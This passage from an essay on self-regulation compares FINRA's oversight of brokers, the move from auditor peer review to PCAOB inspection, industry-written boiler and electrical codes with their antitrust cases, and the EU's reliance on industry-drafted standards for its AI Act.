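FINRA publishes every broker's disciplinary history in BrokerCheck, a free online database. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to follow the roughly 1.2 million people who worked as registered financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Their definition of misconduct included customer complaints that ended in a payment, sanctions by a regulator and dismissals after allegations.

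Seven per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 per cent did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employed more offenders than usual. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly and less educated people.

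Some of these records probably overstate the offence, because a firm may settle a weak complaint to save on legal fees. If most records were like that, they would hardly predict future misconduct so well. The study is better evidence of weak enforcement than of capture. FINRA had the information, published it, and still let many repeat offenders keep their licences. The study has no comparison group of similar brokers licensed by a government agency, so it can't show that an agency would have barred more repeat offenders.

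FINRA did eventually address the problem of firms that employ many such brokers. A rule the SEC approved in 2021 lets FINRA require a firm with far more misconduct than its peers to lock away money that could later pay harmed customers.

The records are also incomplete, because brokers can ask an arbitrator in FINRA's own dispute forum to erase a customer's complaint. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that arbitrators granted most of the 6,660 requests it collected from 2007 to 2016, although FINRA had described erasure as an extraordinary remedy. Many hearings were one-sided because customers who had already settled had little reason to attend and object.

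Honigsberg and Jacob found that brokers with erased records were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had been removing only false complaints, these brokers should have behaved about as well afterwards as anyone else. The erased complaints had evidently contained information that investors could have used.

Under rules that took effect in October 2023, many requests go to three specially trained arbitrators, who must agree unanimously, and state regulators can take part in the hearing. The rules are meaningfully stricter, and they came after years of outside criticism and long after the brokers in the sample had cleaned their records.

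FINRA's defenders can fairly say that brokers face closer scrutiny than other people who sell financial products. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, studied advisers who left FINRA's jurisdiction and kept working under other regulators, such as state insurance departments. Some of them had already committed serious misconduct and went on to harm more customers, so a strict regulator may just move the problem to a more lenient one.

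### Madoff, Stanford and two sets of inspectors

Two enormous frauds collapsed in the winter of 2008–09. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, had run a scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Allen Stanford had sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua, partly through a Texas brokerage that belonged to FINRA.

FINRA asked a committee of its public governors, chaired by the former head of the US government's audit office, to find out why its examiners had missed both frauds. The committee interviewed staff and went through old examination files. It reported in 2009 that the organisation had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 that Stanford's certificates might be fraudulent. Staff didn't follow up the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that a foreign bank's certificates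 were securities and so within their authority.

The committee's findings on Madoff were milder. The fraud ran through his advisory business, which was supervised by the SEC, not FINRA. But FINRA and the NASD had examined Madoff's brokerage regularly for two decades, and the committee thought examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. It recommended a specialist fraud unit and better ways to pass serious tips up the organisation. According to Thomas, the Madoff case prompted FINRA to create its whistleblower office.

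The report is fairly damning about Stanford, even though a regulator reviewing its own failure has an obvious reason to be gentle. It includes the finding about the five warnings, the sort of detail an organisation protecting itself would have preferred to leave out.

The SEC did no better. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations. In all five, staff failed to take the basic step of checking with an independent third party whether Madoff's trades had happened. The SEC's record on Stanford was arguably worse than FINRA's. Its Fort Worth examiners concluded after each of four examinations, the first in 1997, that the certificates were probably a fraud. A second inspector general's report found that enforcement lawyers had neglected the matter, partly because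 their managers preferred quick and simple cases.

So the frauds are poor evidence against self-regulation in particular. The SEC also missed Madoff, and it had no members to protect, unlike the industry body in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. Inspectors who stay within their legal remit and work through routine checks can overlook a huge fraud, whether they work for the government or the industry.

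A stronger point in FINRA's favour is that it examines every brokerage every four years. Investment advisers have no industry regulator, and SEC staff reported in 2011 that the agency had examined only about 9 per cent of them in the previous year. At that rate, an adviser would be examined less than once every 11 years on average. Congress controls the SEC's budget and has been reluctant to pay for more examiners, whereas FINRA can bill its members.

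### Punishing the largest members

FINRA punishes big firms. In 2014 it fined ten investment banks, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citigroup, a total of $43.5 million after they offered favourable research to win work on a planned share sale by Toys "R" Us. No bank paid more than $5 million, which is trivial for banks this large.

In 2021, Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million, including compensation for customers, over misleading information and service failures. It was the largest penalty FINRA had ordered up to that time. Robinhood was a large firm by then, but it was also a newcomer whose commission-free trading had forced established brokers to cut their prices. The penalty may well have been deserved, but it is weaker evidence that an industry body will be hard on its most powerful members than a comparable fine on one of the old Wall Street banks would be.

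Government enforcement has a similar bias. Gadinis (2012), in *The SEC and the Financial Industry*, compared the SEC's cases against large and small brokerages. Cases against large firms more often ended with action against the company alone. For similar violations and harm, employees of large firms were also less likely to be banned from the industry. Large firms can afford better lawyers, and it's easier to blame one person in an office of ten than in a bank of 50,000. Moving enforcement from FINRA to the SEC probably wouldn't remove that advantage.

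### A friendlier regulator in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 FINRA began a broad set of changes called FINRA Forward. It offered staff voluntary buyouts and merged enforcement with the departments that supervise firms and watch the markets. It budgeted about 10 per cent less for operating expenses in 2026 than in 2025.

FINRA wasn't short of money. It expects 2026 revenue to exceed spending by $165 million, even after one-time costs, and it has given members $150 million in rebates over two years. Its 2025 fees were close to their lowest share of members' income in at least 15 years. FINRA attributes the savings to greater efficiency, which may explain some of them. But industry funding supports the case for self-regulation only to the extent that the regulator spends the money on regulating.

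FINRA also gives firms more warning now by telling them in advance which quarter it expects to announce their examination in, according to Free Writings & Perspectives' *FINRA Aims to Strengthen Examination Program Through Innovation, Transparency* (2026). This probably won't help a firm conceal old trades, which leave records in many places, but it could help a firm that neglects supervision look diligent for a few months.

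A pilot programme goes further by letting a firm report, investigate and fix a problem without facing a FINRA investigation at the same time (Gibson Dunn, 2026). This might reveal breaches that examiners would never have found. It also makes the firm the first to judge how serious its own breach was, so a lot depends on how carefully FINRA checks that judgement.

In July 2025, FINRA also hired Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, and Paul Eckert, a law professor, to review its enforcement programme. Their report appeared on 30 June 2026. It changes no rules by itself (Kopp, *FINRA Enforcement*, 2026), but FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, has promised to draw on it to make enforcement "fair, transparent, and effective" (Foley & Lardner, *FINRA's Review of Its Enforcement Program*, 2026).

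FINRA's disciplinary actions fell 22 per cent, from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The number of actions had been falling for about a decade, so FINRA Forward can't fully explain the decline. Better behaviour by brokers could account for part of it.

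PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* reports a harsher explanation. PIABA's representative, testifying to Congress, accused FINRA of appeasing the industry to survive. FINRA was facing lawsuits and a proposal in Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative government, to abolish it and give its work to the SEC. This account of FINRA's motives is a guess, but it is consistent with the timing. PIABA's lawyers earn their living from claims against brokers, and they were also fighting FINRA's proposed arbitration changes, which they said would make it harder for investors to get a hearing.

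It also points to a gap in the theory that government pressure keeps an industry body strict. The theory assumes that the government wants tougher enforcement than the body's members do. When the government wants lighter regulation, an industry body that fears for its survival has good reason to relax its enforcement.

In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. The new board would have between 13 and 20 members, including the chief executive. Industry would hold seven of the 13 seats on the smallest board, an outright majority, and ten of the 20 on the largest, one short of a majority. Industry governors could also hold a majority on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. The SEC took comments until 4 December 2026.

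According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflicts that led to the 1996 order, and that professional staff now make enforcement decisions. The sale did end FINRA's interest in the success of one market. But the SEC had also found that dealers influenced how the NASD disciplined them, and members can do that whether or not their regulator owns a stock exchange.

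The public majority's record is mixed at best. The NASD had its reformed board when it ignored the warnings about Stanford, and a FINRA board with more public than industry governors oversaw the years when records were easy to erase and approved the 2026 budget cuts. Public governors work part-time, depend on staff for information and often come from finance. Still, they can outvote the industry when they notice a problem and care enough to act. Under the new proposal, they would need the support of at least one industry governor, even if the chief executive sided with them.

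## Auditors: peer review and its replacement by an outside inspector

American companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts that an outside accounting firm has audited, or checked for serious errors. The company chooses and pays its auditor. Until 2002, auditors also inspected each other under a programme run by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Congress then gave the job to a new body outside the profession, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Researchers could therefore compare the same firms under both systems, though imperfectly, because the 2002 law also changed much else about company accounts.

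### How auditors reviewed each other

Peer review began as a way to avoid government inspection. After several large companies collapsed in the 1970s, congressional investigators proposed that a public agency inspect auditors. The AICPA responded in 1977 with a voluntary peer review programme, according to *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies. Too few firms joined. More frauds followed in the 1980s, the SEC threatened to start its own inspections, and in January 1988 the AICPA's members voted to make reviews compulsory, an idea they had rejected in an earlier vote. This is close to what DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts, which is that an industry body tightens its rules when a government threatens to step in.

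A firm that audited public companies had a peer review every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the records auditors keep of what they checked. They assessed whether the firm had sensible quality controls and followed them, but did not directly test whether its audits had reached the right answer. The AICPA also barred them from examining any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, which must have excluded some of the most suspicious ones.

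The reviewed firm paid for the review and could choose its reviewer. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) covers 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. The firm had picked another audit firm as its reviewer in 914 of them, and the AICPA had assembled the review team in only 14. The AICPA barred two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breaches of that rule.

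Reviewers gave a "modified" opinion for serious weaknesses and an "adverse" one for very serious weaknesses. Only 41 of the 1,001 firms received either. Another 507 passed with at least one lesser weakness on the public record. Critics often pointed out that none of the largest firms had ever failed.

A Public Oversight Board supervised the system, but it could not punish firms and relied on the AICPA for funding. Lennox and Pittman (2010) note in *Auditing the auditors* that the AICPA withdrew the funding when the two argued about the extent of the board's authority. The SEC could take action against individual auditors but had no inspection programme of its own.

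### Arthur Andersen's last review

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In the month of the bankruptcy, Deloitte & Touche, another of the five, gave Andersen a clean peer review. Andersen admitted soon afterwards that its staff had shredded Enron documents.

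Deloitte could have given Andersen a clean review without favoring a fellow audit firm. Andersen had thousands of clients, and a reviewer who samples a few of them can easily miss one terrible audit. The AICPA's own rule would also have kept reviewers away from Enron's audit once investors had sued over it. But a system that could pass Andersen at that time did not protect investors. Enron's shareholders and employees bore most of the loss, and Andersen collapsed in 2002.

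WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, revealed an even larger fraud that June. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. The Act made the PCAOB responsible for writing auditing standards, inspecting the auditors of public companies and punishing them. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Public companies fund the board through fees in proportion to their market value, so auditors can't cut off its money as the AICPA had done to the old board. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms every three years, and the firms have no say in who inspects them.

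### Were peer reviews worthless?

Peer review had a better record than its reputation in 2002 suggested. Hilary and Lennox counted how many public clients each firm gained and lost in the year after its review. Firms with clean reviews had 3.5 per cent more clients on average, and firms with modified or adverse reviews had 6.8 per cent fewer. The reviews were not associated with client changes in the year before publication, so clients were probably responding to the reviews rather than to what they already knew about the firms.

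The result mostly concerns small firms, though. The typical firm in the sample had 25 staff and one public client, and Hilary and Lennox excluded Andersen because its review appeared during the scandal. A company choosing between two local auditors may well have read their peer reviews, but that is little evidence of whether Deloitte would have been willing to fail Andersen.

Letting firms choose their reviewers did real damage. Lennox and Pittman looked at 907 pairs of consecutive reviews of the same firm. In 26 of these, the earlier opinion had been modified or adverse, and 18 of those 26 firms then changed reviewer, compared with about a third of the other firms. The sample of 26 is small, and there was only weak statistical evidence that switching led to a better opinion, but it's fairly clear that the firms that switched were hoping for one.

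Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, compared 407 firms' last peer reviews with their first PCAOB reports. Firms that had chosen their own reviewers, or reviewers with likely ties to them, tended to receive peer reviews that were more favorable than the later PCAOB reports. The AI companies that have promised to hire outside auditors will likewise be choosing who checks them.

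Rivalry seems to have made reviewers stricter. Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave harsher opinions when they competed with the firm under review. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if they had offices within 50 miles of each other. A competitor might be harsh because it hopes to win the other firm's clients. Anantharaman suggests, more charitably, that reviewers from the same area or industry understood the firm better. Local reviewers were tougher than the PCAOB later was. Letting firms choose their reviewers may therefore have been a bigger problem than having auditors review each other.

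Firms could also influence the evidence reviewers saw. In a survey by Russell and Armitage that Löhlein describes, nearly half of the firms had worked on the selected papers before handing them to the reviewer. A fifth could choose which audits the reviewer saw, and most of those chose safe ones.

### Tougher inspectors who publish less

A PCAOB report lists the serious defects that inspectors found in particular audits. Unlike the reports that peer reviewers published, it omits an overall grade for the firm and criticism of the firm's quality controls. The law keeps that criticism secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

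Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports issued up to the end of 2007 and found no reliable link between the number of defects and a firm's later gains or losses of clients. Of the 149 reports with more than one defect, 48 preceded a net gain in clients and 51 a net loss. They concluded that the public knew less about the quality of audit firms than it had under peer review. The PCAOB had found the peer reviews useful and inspected many of the firms with the worst reviews first.

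Löhlein's survey suggests that conclusion is too strong. Several other studies found that clients or investors did react to PCAOB reports. One, which covered 748 inspections, found that firms with defects were more likely to lose clients. The reports are also meant to do more than inform clients. A company with something to hide may prefer a careless auditor, and the secrecy rule gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly. But the rule also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the PCAOB accepts poor fixes.

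The switch to independent inspectors may also have reduced reviewers' expertise. Peer reviewers were practising auditors, whereas PCAOB inspectors have left the profession, though they had spent an average of 12 years in it. In another survey that Löhlein cites, most of the 107 audit partners who answered thought PCAOB inspectors understood their methods less well than their own firms' internal reviewers did. These partners had a reason to think poorly of the inspectors, who find fault with their work.

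### Did audits get better?

The best evidence comes from foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. These auditors must be open to PCAOB inspection, but some governments refused to let the inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and issued more going-concern opinions, which are warnings that a company may not survive the next year. Their clients also made less use of accounting choices to make their profits look better.

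Auditors might issue extra warnings just to be safe if they fear an inspector, so more warnings don't always mean better audits. That objection applies less to the change in clients' profits. The benefit also seems to have spread beyond American investors. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that had no American listing but used auditors registered with the PCAOB, and found that their audits improved after the auditors' first inspections.

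Lamoreaux's comparison also helps answer whether the people who write standards should be kept away from inspection. The 2002 law took both jobs from the profession and gave them together to the PCAOB. But foreign auditors of American-listed companies had to follow the same auditing standards whether or not inspectors could visit, so different standards can't explain the gap between the two groups. The PCAOB had also begun by adopting the AICPA's existing standards, so its early inspectors were largely checking firms against rules the profession had written.

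This suggests that an industry can safely do much of the drafting if it doesn't control the inspections. But auditors had decades of experience when they wrote those standards, and even a good inspector couldn't make up for large gaps in the rules.

### Small firms leave

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act appears to have driven out mostly bad auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients left the market after the Act. According to Löhlein, that was almost half of the small firms. Those that left had worse reviews and inspections than those that stayed and were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules. The auditors that took over their clients were more willing to issue going-concern opinions.

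Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors*, used different measures and reached a different conclusion. They looked at how often clients later had to correct their accounts and how much clients' profits depended on managers' judgement, and found that the small firms that left were no worse than the small firms that replaced them. The two studies may both be right if the departing firms were bad at paperwork and compliance but audited about as well as their peers. If so, some of the exits entrenched the remaining firms, whatever Congress intended.

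The PCAOB asks less of small firms. In Lennox and Pittman's data, the median inspection took four days at a firm with fewer than 100 public clients and five months at a larger one. But some costs, such as learning the new rules, are about the same for every firm, and a firm with one public client has only one fee to cover them.

Audit costs also rose for organisations that the law didn't regulate, because public companies suddenly needed more audit work and there weren't enough accountants to meet the demand. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* reports that annual fee increases for nonprofits more than doubled, and that private companies cut their use of accountant-checked reports in bank borrowing by 12 per cent. Much of the extra audit work came from other parts of the law, such as new checks on companies' financial controls, so inspections were not the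 only cause.

After Andersen's collapse, four firms audited nearly all the largest companies. Regulators can fine one of the four, but putting it out of business would leave many companies with hardly any choice of auditor.

### KPMG and the stolen lists

KPMG, one of the remaining four, had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked the plans for the next two years. KPMG partners used the 2016 list to review the chosen audits and improve the papers before the inspectors arrived.

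The scheme came out in 2017 after a KPMG partner learned of the leak and reported it inside the firm, which then told the regulators. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because its auditors had also cheated on internal training exams. The fine was roughly half a per cent of the American firm's annual revenue.

The PCAOB was legally independent and had its own funding, but KPMG compromised it by offering its staff careers. This is hard to prevent because audit firms want to hire the people best able to inspect audits. Long waiting periods before inspectors can join a firm they inspected would help, but would also make inspectors harder to recruit. Still, KPMG needed stolen secrets to do what many firms had done openly under peer review, and people lost their jobs over it.

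### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate's rules adviser found that the measure didn't belong in a budget bill, and it was dropped. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The PCAOB still exists, but the SEC chooses its members and so can change its direction without a new law.

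The PCAOB has since become friendlier to the firms it inspects. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to rescind parts of a 2024 standard, including a requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In June it also set up a process for firms to ask it for guidance (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*). That process could prevent honest mistakes and is not by itself a sign of capture.

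Enforcement continues. In November the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, including one for the global networks that the largest firms belong to (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It will take a few years of inspection reports and penalties to show whether the units bring more cases against those firms.

A merger with the SEC would remove a layer of bureaucracy and make it clearer who was responsible for a failure. The main risk is that Congress would underfund inspections, as it has underfunded the SEC's examinations of investment advisers. Keeping the fees on public companies and reserving them for inspecting auditors would avoid most of that risk.

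## Boilers, electrical conduit and European AI standards: rules written in committees

The auditors' record suggests that an industry can draft decent rules as long as somebody else inspects. Engineers have worked that way for more than a century. Their committees write standards for boilers, wiring and thousands of other products, and governments and insurers do most of the inspecting. The European Union has chosen a similar method for much of its AI law.

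### How a standards committee works

A standards committee usually belongs to a private nonprofit body, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) or the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). Its members are volunteers, but most work for firms with a stake in the result. According to a brief that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed in the 1980s, the groups that developed the NFPA's National Electrical Code included equipment manufacturers, the electricians' union, contractors, power companies, builders, hospitals and testing laboratories.

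The NFPA tries to balance the interests on its committees rather than expecting members to be neutral, and allows no single type of interest more than a third of a committee's votes. According to *NEC survives ANSI appeal*, an article in the electrical trade magazine *EC&M*, committee members are there to argue for their own side. But members of the council that hears appeals must declare any interest they have and leave the meeting.

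Someone proposes a change, the committee votes, the public comments, and the committee votes again. A change to the electrical code has traditionally needed two thirds of the committee, so a group with a third of the seats needs only one ally to block it. EC&M's *NFPA board hears appeals* describes a dispute over one proposal after a comment supporting it fell one vote short. Other bodies work by consensus, which normally means that no important party still objects.

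The finished standard has no legal force until a state or city passes a law requiring people to follow it. The law usually names the document instead of copying it out, which is known as adoption by reference. Legislators get thousands of pages of engineering almost free. They can refuse or amend any of it, but few have staff who could tell them what to change. Even without a law, a product that fails the standard may be hard to sell, because insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories use it too.

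### The boiler code

A steam boiler holds water under pressure at a temperature well above its normal boiling point. If the shell splits, the pressure drops and some of the water instantly turns to steam, which takes up far more space. By a commonly cited estimate, at least 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910, and by 1910 there were 1,300 to 1,400 explosions a year. The yearly figure probably includes many small failures.

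On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the wooden building collapsed and burned. The disaster killed 58 people and injured about 150. Another explosion wrecked a shoe factory in nearby Lynn the next year, and in 1907 Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules. The state's chief boiler inspector chaired it, and the other seats went to boiler makers, boiler users, insurers and the engineers who ran boilers.

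Ohio adopted its own rules in 1911, and manufacturers now faced the prospect that a boiler legal in one state would be illegal in the next. That year ASME set up a committee to write a uniform code. Its president, E. D. Meier, ran a boiler company and had led the manufacturers' trade association. ASME published the first edition of the code in 1915.

The code set measurable requirements for materials, riveting and safety valves, and required a new boiler to withstand about five times its working pressure. ASME later cut that margin to four and then to three and a half as steel and methods of calculation improved, because better knowledge can justify loosening a standard when it shows that the old margin was larger than necessary.

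ASME could not shut down a factory that ignored its boiler code. State laws made the code compulsory, and an inspector from the state or an insurance company had to examine the boiler. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s, and it lost money when a boiler it insured blew up. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which qualifies inspectors to a common standard. By the early 1980s, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the code, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

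Boiler explosions became rare even though working pressures rose. The National Board recorded about 130 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels in the ten years to 2001, little more than twice the toll at Brockton.

The code was only one reason explosions became rarer. Steel improved, welding replaced rivets, and factories that switched to electric motors no longer needed their own boilers. Historians also emphasise inspection and law. John Burke's study of American steamboats, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), attributes a fall in explosions to a federal law of 1852 that tightened inspection and required engineers to hold licences. Engineers had understood much about the causes for years before that, but many boat owners had done little about them.

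Manufacturers had good reasons to write a strict boiler code. Buyers wanted strong boilers because an explosion could kill their workers and wreck their buildings, and they were represented on the committee. So were insurers, who would have had to pay for the damage if the code was lenient. Manufacturers who already built good boilers also stood to gain from a code that kept out cheap, weak ones, and in this case the public gained too.

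### A letter about fuel cutoffs

The boiler code's success made ASME's opinion valuable. If the water in a boiler runs low, the boiler can overheat and even explode, so the code requires a device that cuts off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. In the mid-1960s a small rival, Hydrolevel, began selling a different kind, which used a probe in the side of the boiler. It cut the fuel only after a brief delay, so that bubbling water wouldn't keep setting it off.

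In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler. They planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and James and Hardin helped draft it so that the answer would be no.

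Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter. ASME's staff routinely passed it to Hardin, the subcommittee chairman, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He avoided showing his reply to the rest of the subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial". An ASME employee signed it on ASME paper without checking it. In the reply, Hardin warned that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level.

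That was poor engineering as well as a conflict of interest. The appeals court pointed out that a device with a brief delay could still cut the fuel in time if its probe was placed high enough in the boiler. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen now told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and complained to ASME in 1972. By then James chaired the subcommittee. ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the "intent" of the original letter and added a warning James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After The Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, an ASME committee investigated, failed to discover James's part in the first letter and concluded that everyone had acted properly.

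James's role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the case came to trial, the company sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for scrap value.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the court entered a judgment against it of about $7.5 million, more than half its annual budget. The appeals court upheld the verdict but thought the damages excessive. In May 1982 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable. After a second trial over the damages, the case settled for $4.75 million.

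The case established that a standards body is liable under antitrust law when people who appear to act for it use its name to harm a competitor, even if the body neither approved their conduct nor gained from it. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would benefit from knowing as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing.

Justice Powell, dissenting, objected that the firms that profited had paid a fraction of what ASME, a nonprofit, faced. He added that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that a single fraudulent answer had exposed the whole organisation to ruin. His complaint about who paid was fair, but the majority had the better argument about prevention, because only ASME could change its procedures. It did so by starting to publish its written answers, some of which turned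 out to need correction.

In 1973 a colleague had recommended keeping James on, citing his "efforts and skill in influencing the various code making bodies" in favour of company products. The company held more than 70 per cent of the market. The manipulation looks like part of a business strategy, which makes it harder to dismiss as a lapse by two volunteers over one bad letter.

### The steel makers pack a meeting

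There was a similar fight over how the electrical code should treat conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Almost all conduit was steel until Indian Head, a plastics manufacturer, began offering a flexible plastic version, which it said was cheaper to install and less likely to short-circuit. But there was some scientific reason to fear that the plastic could give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

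The responsible NFPA committee approved plastic conduit in December 1979. The proposal then went to the association's 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could reject it. Any new member who paid the fee and attended could vote.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with their own people. They recruited 230 new members, 155 of them through Allied. The recruits included salesmen, staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel interests spent more than $100,000 on membership, registration and travel. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke on the proposal.

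Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, it would have won by 390 to 164, assuming they all voted as instructed. The NFPA's board rejected an appeal, finding that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them.

A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled to $11.4 million. The jury also found that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. A firm can both believe its safety argument and profit from it, and outsiders may be unable to tell which motive mattered more.

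Allied's main defence was that it had been lobbying. American antitrust law protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that hurts their rivals, and many governments copied the electrical code into law almost automatically. The trial judge accepted this argument and threw out the verdict. The appeals court restored it, and in June 1988 the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two.

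The ruling applies to a firm that has an economic interest in a standard and helps a private association decide on it, when the association's members include competitors, customers and suppliers. Such a firm has no special protection from liability for the damage the standard itself causes in the market. It may present evidence and argue as hard as it likes, but it may not pack the association with voters who share its interest, and following the association's written rules is no defence.

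Two limits weaken the ruling. Indian Head had not sought damages for harm caused by laws that copied the code, so the Court didn't decide whether Allied should pay for that harm. Companies can also still lobby legislators directly, and even a deceptive publicity campaign can be immune from antitrust liability. Justice White objected in dissent that people who write safety codes would now have to defend their work in antitrust suits.

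The NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, so the steel makers had delayed full approval by about six years. Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs would predict this kind of entrenchment.

In both cases the victim was a competitor with a product to sell and the money to hire lawyers. Antitrust law works reasonably well for such victims, though slowly. Hydrolevel waited 11 years from the letter to the Supreme Court's ruling. The law helps far less when a committee makes a standard too weak, because the people endangered may not know that a stricter draft existed, and competitors have no reason to sue.

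### Europe asks industry for AI standards

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its longest list of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, among other things. The Act doesn't specify how biased a system may be or how much testing is enough.

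The European Commission left much of this to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023 it asked them for standards on ten topics, and they gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission accepts it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume the company complies with the parts of the law the standard covers.

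A company can show that it meets the Act without following the standard, but few are likely to do so, since they would have to persuade a regulator without an agreed test. Makers of most high-risk systems also assess their own products. One company could therefore help write a standard, apply it and declare that its own product complies, and the first outside check might come after something had gone wrong.

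CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of JTC 21's members. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

| Background | People found | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
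| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members.

The count is useful but incomplete, since the Commission put the true membership at more than 200. Consultants looking for clients have more reason to advertise their membership online than civil servants do, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who does so. If every missing member came from outside industry, industry's share would fall below 40 per cent, but that seems unlikely because the Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants.

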